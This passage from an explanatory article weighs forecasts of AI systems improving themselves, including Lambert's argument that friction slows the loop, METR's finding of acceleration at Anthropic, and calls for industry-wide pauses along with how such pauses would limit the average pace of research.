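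Naam expects AI systems to eventually improve themselves without human help, and to become superhuman in areas such as formal mathematics, where software can check every answer. He doubts that this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough. But he grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects the loop to weaken as it runs. In *Lossy self-improvement* (22 March 2026), he lists three requirements for an explosion: AI systems must be able to keep producing better successors, each improvement must lead to a bigger one, and the process must not lose efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three.

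Agents do best when they can aim at a single score, which slows the loop because a good language model has to improve on many measures at once. The best researchers excel at making many ideas work together. In Lambert's experience, more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training comes from the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, because developers have to achieve those gains without making the model worse at other things. He also expects additional agents and compute to produce more and more repetition.

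Lambert still predicted a year or more of rapid progress. He thinks the trend will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve in hindsight, though he does not tie this to a particular measure. On the ECI, even a steady threefold yearly gain in efficiency appears as a straight line, so acceleration would appear as a steeper line. METR found that Anthropic's line got steeper after October 2025. Further steepening would count against Lambert's forecast, but it could still be right if the slope rose once and now stays the same.

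### Pauses and slower development

Most forecasts of fast progress assume that companies move as quickly as they can, but companies or governments may decide to slow down or pause. Mowshowitz points out that either choice would push the forecast dates back.

On 12 September 2026, while METR was still examining his company's data, Amodei called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, as ETV Bharat notes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. NVIDIA head Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it.

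At today's pace, a short pause would sacrifice little progress. A company with a research speed-up of 2 loses four weeks of ordinary progress when it stops for two weeks. Regular checks would reduce the average speed-up much more if AI research became very fast. Suppose a company stops for three months after every year's worth of ordinary progress to test the new models and improve its safeguards. With a speed-up of 2, it works for six months between stops, so its average speed-up is 1.33. With a speed-up of 10, it works for a little over five weeks between stops, and its average is only 2.9. Even infinitely fast research would give an average of only 4, because the three-month stops would limit overall progress in the way that slow code limits a program's speed under Amdahl's law.

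Companies might not accept such a limit, since each has a reason to continue if it expects its competitors to. Anthropic itself kept training new models around the time of Amodei's call, and their scores helped convince METR that the company was accelerating. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause and governments to then reach an international agreement.

The effect would also depend on what the companies paused. If they stopped only their largest training runs, researchers and AI systems could keep looking for better algorithms in small experiments. The companies could then use these algorithms as soon as they resumed, which would make up for part of the delay. Limits on research compute would slow the search for algorithms too. Tadepalli favours such limits because of how much experiments seem to have contributed to Anthropic's acceleration.
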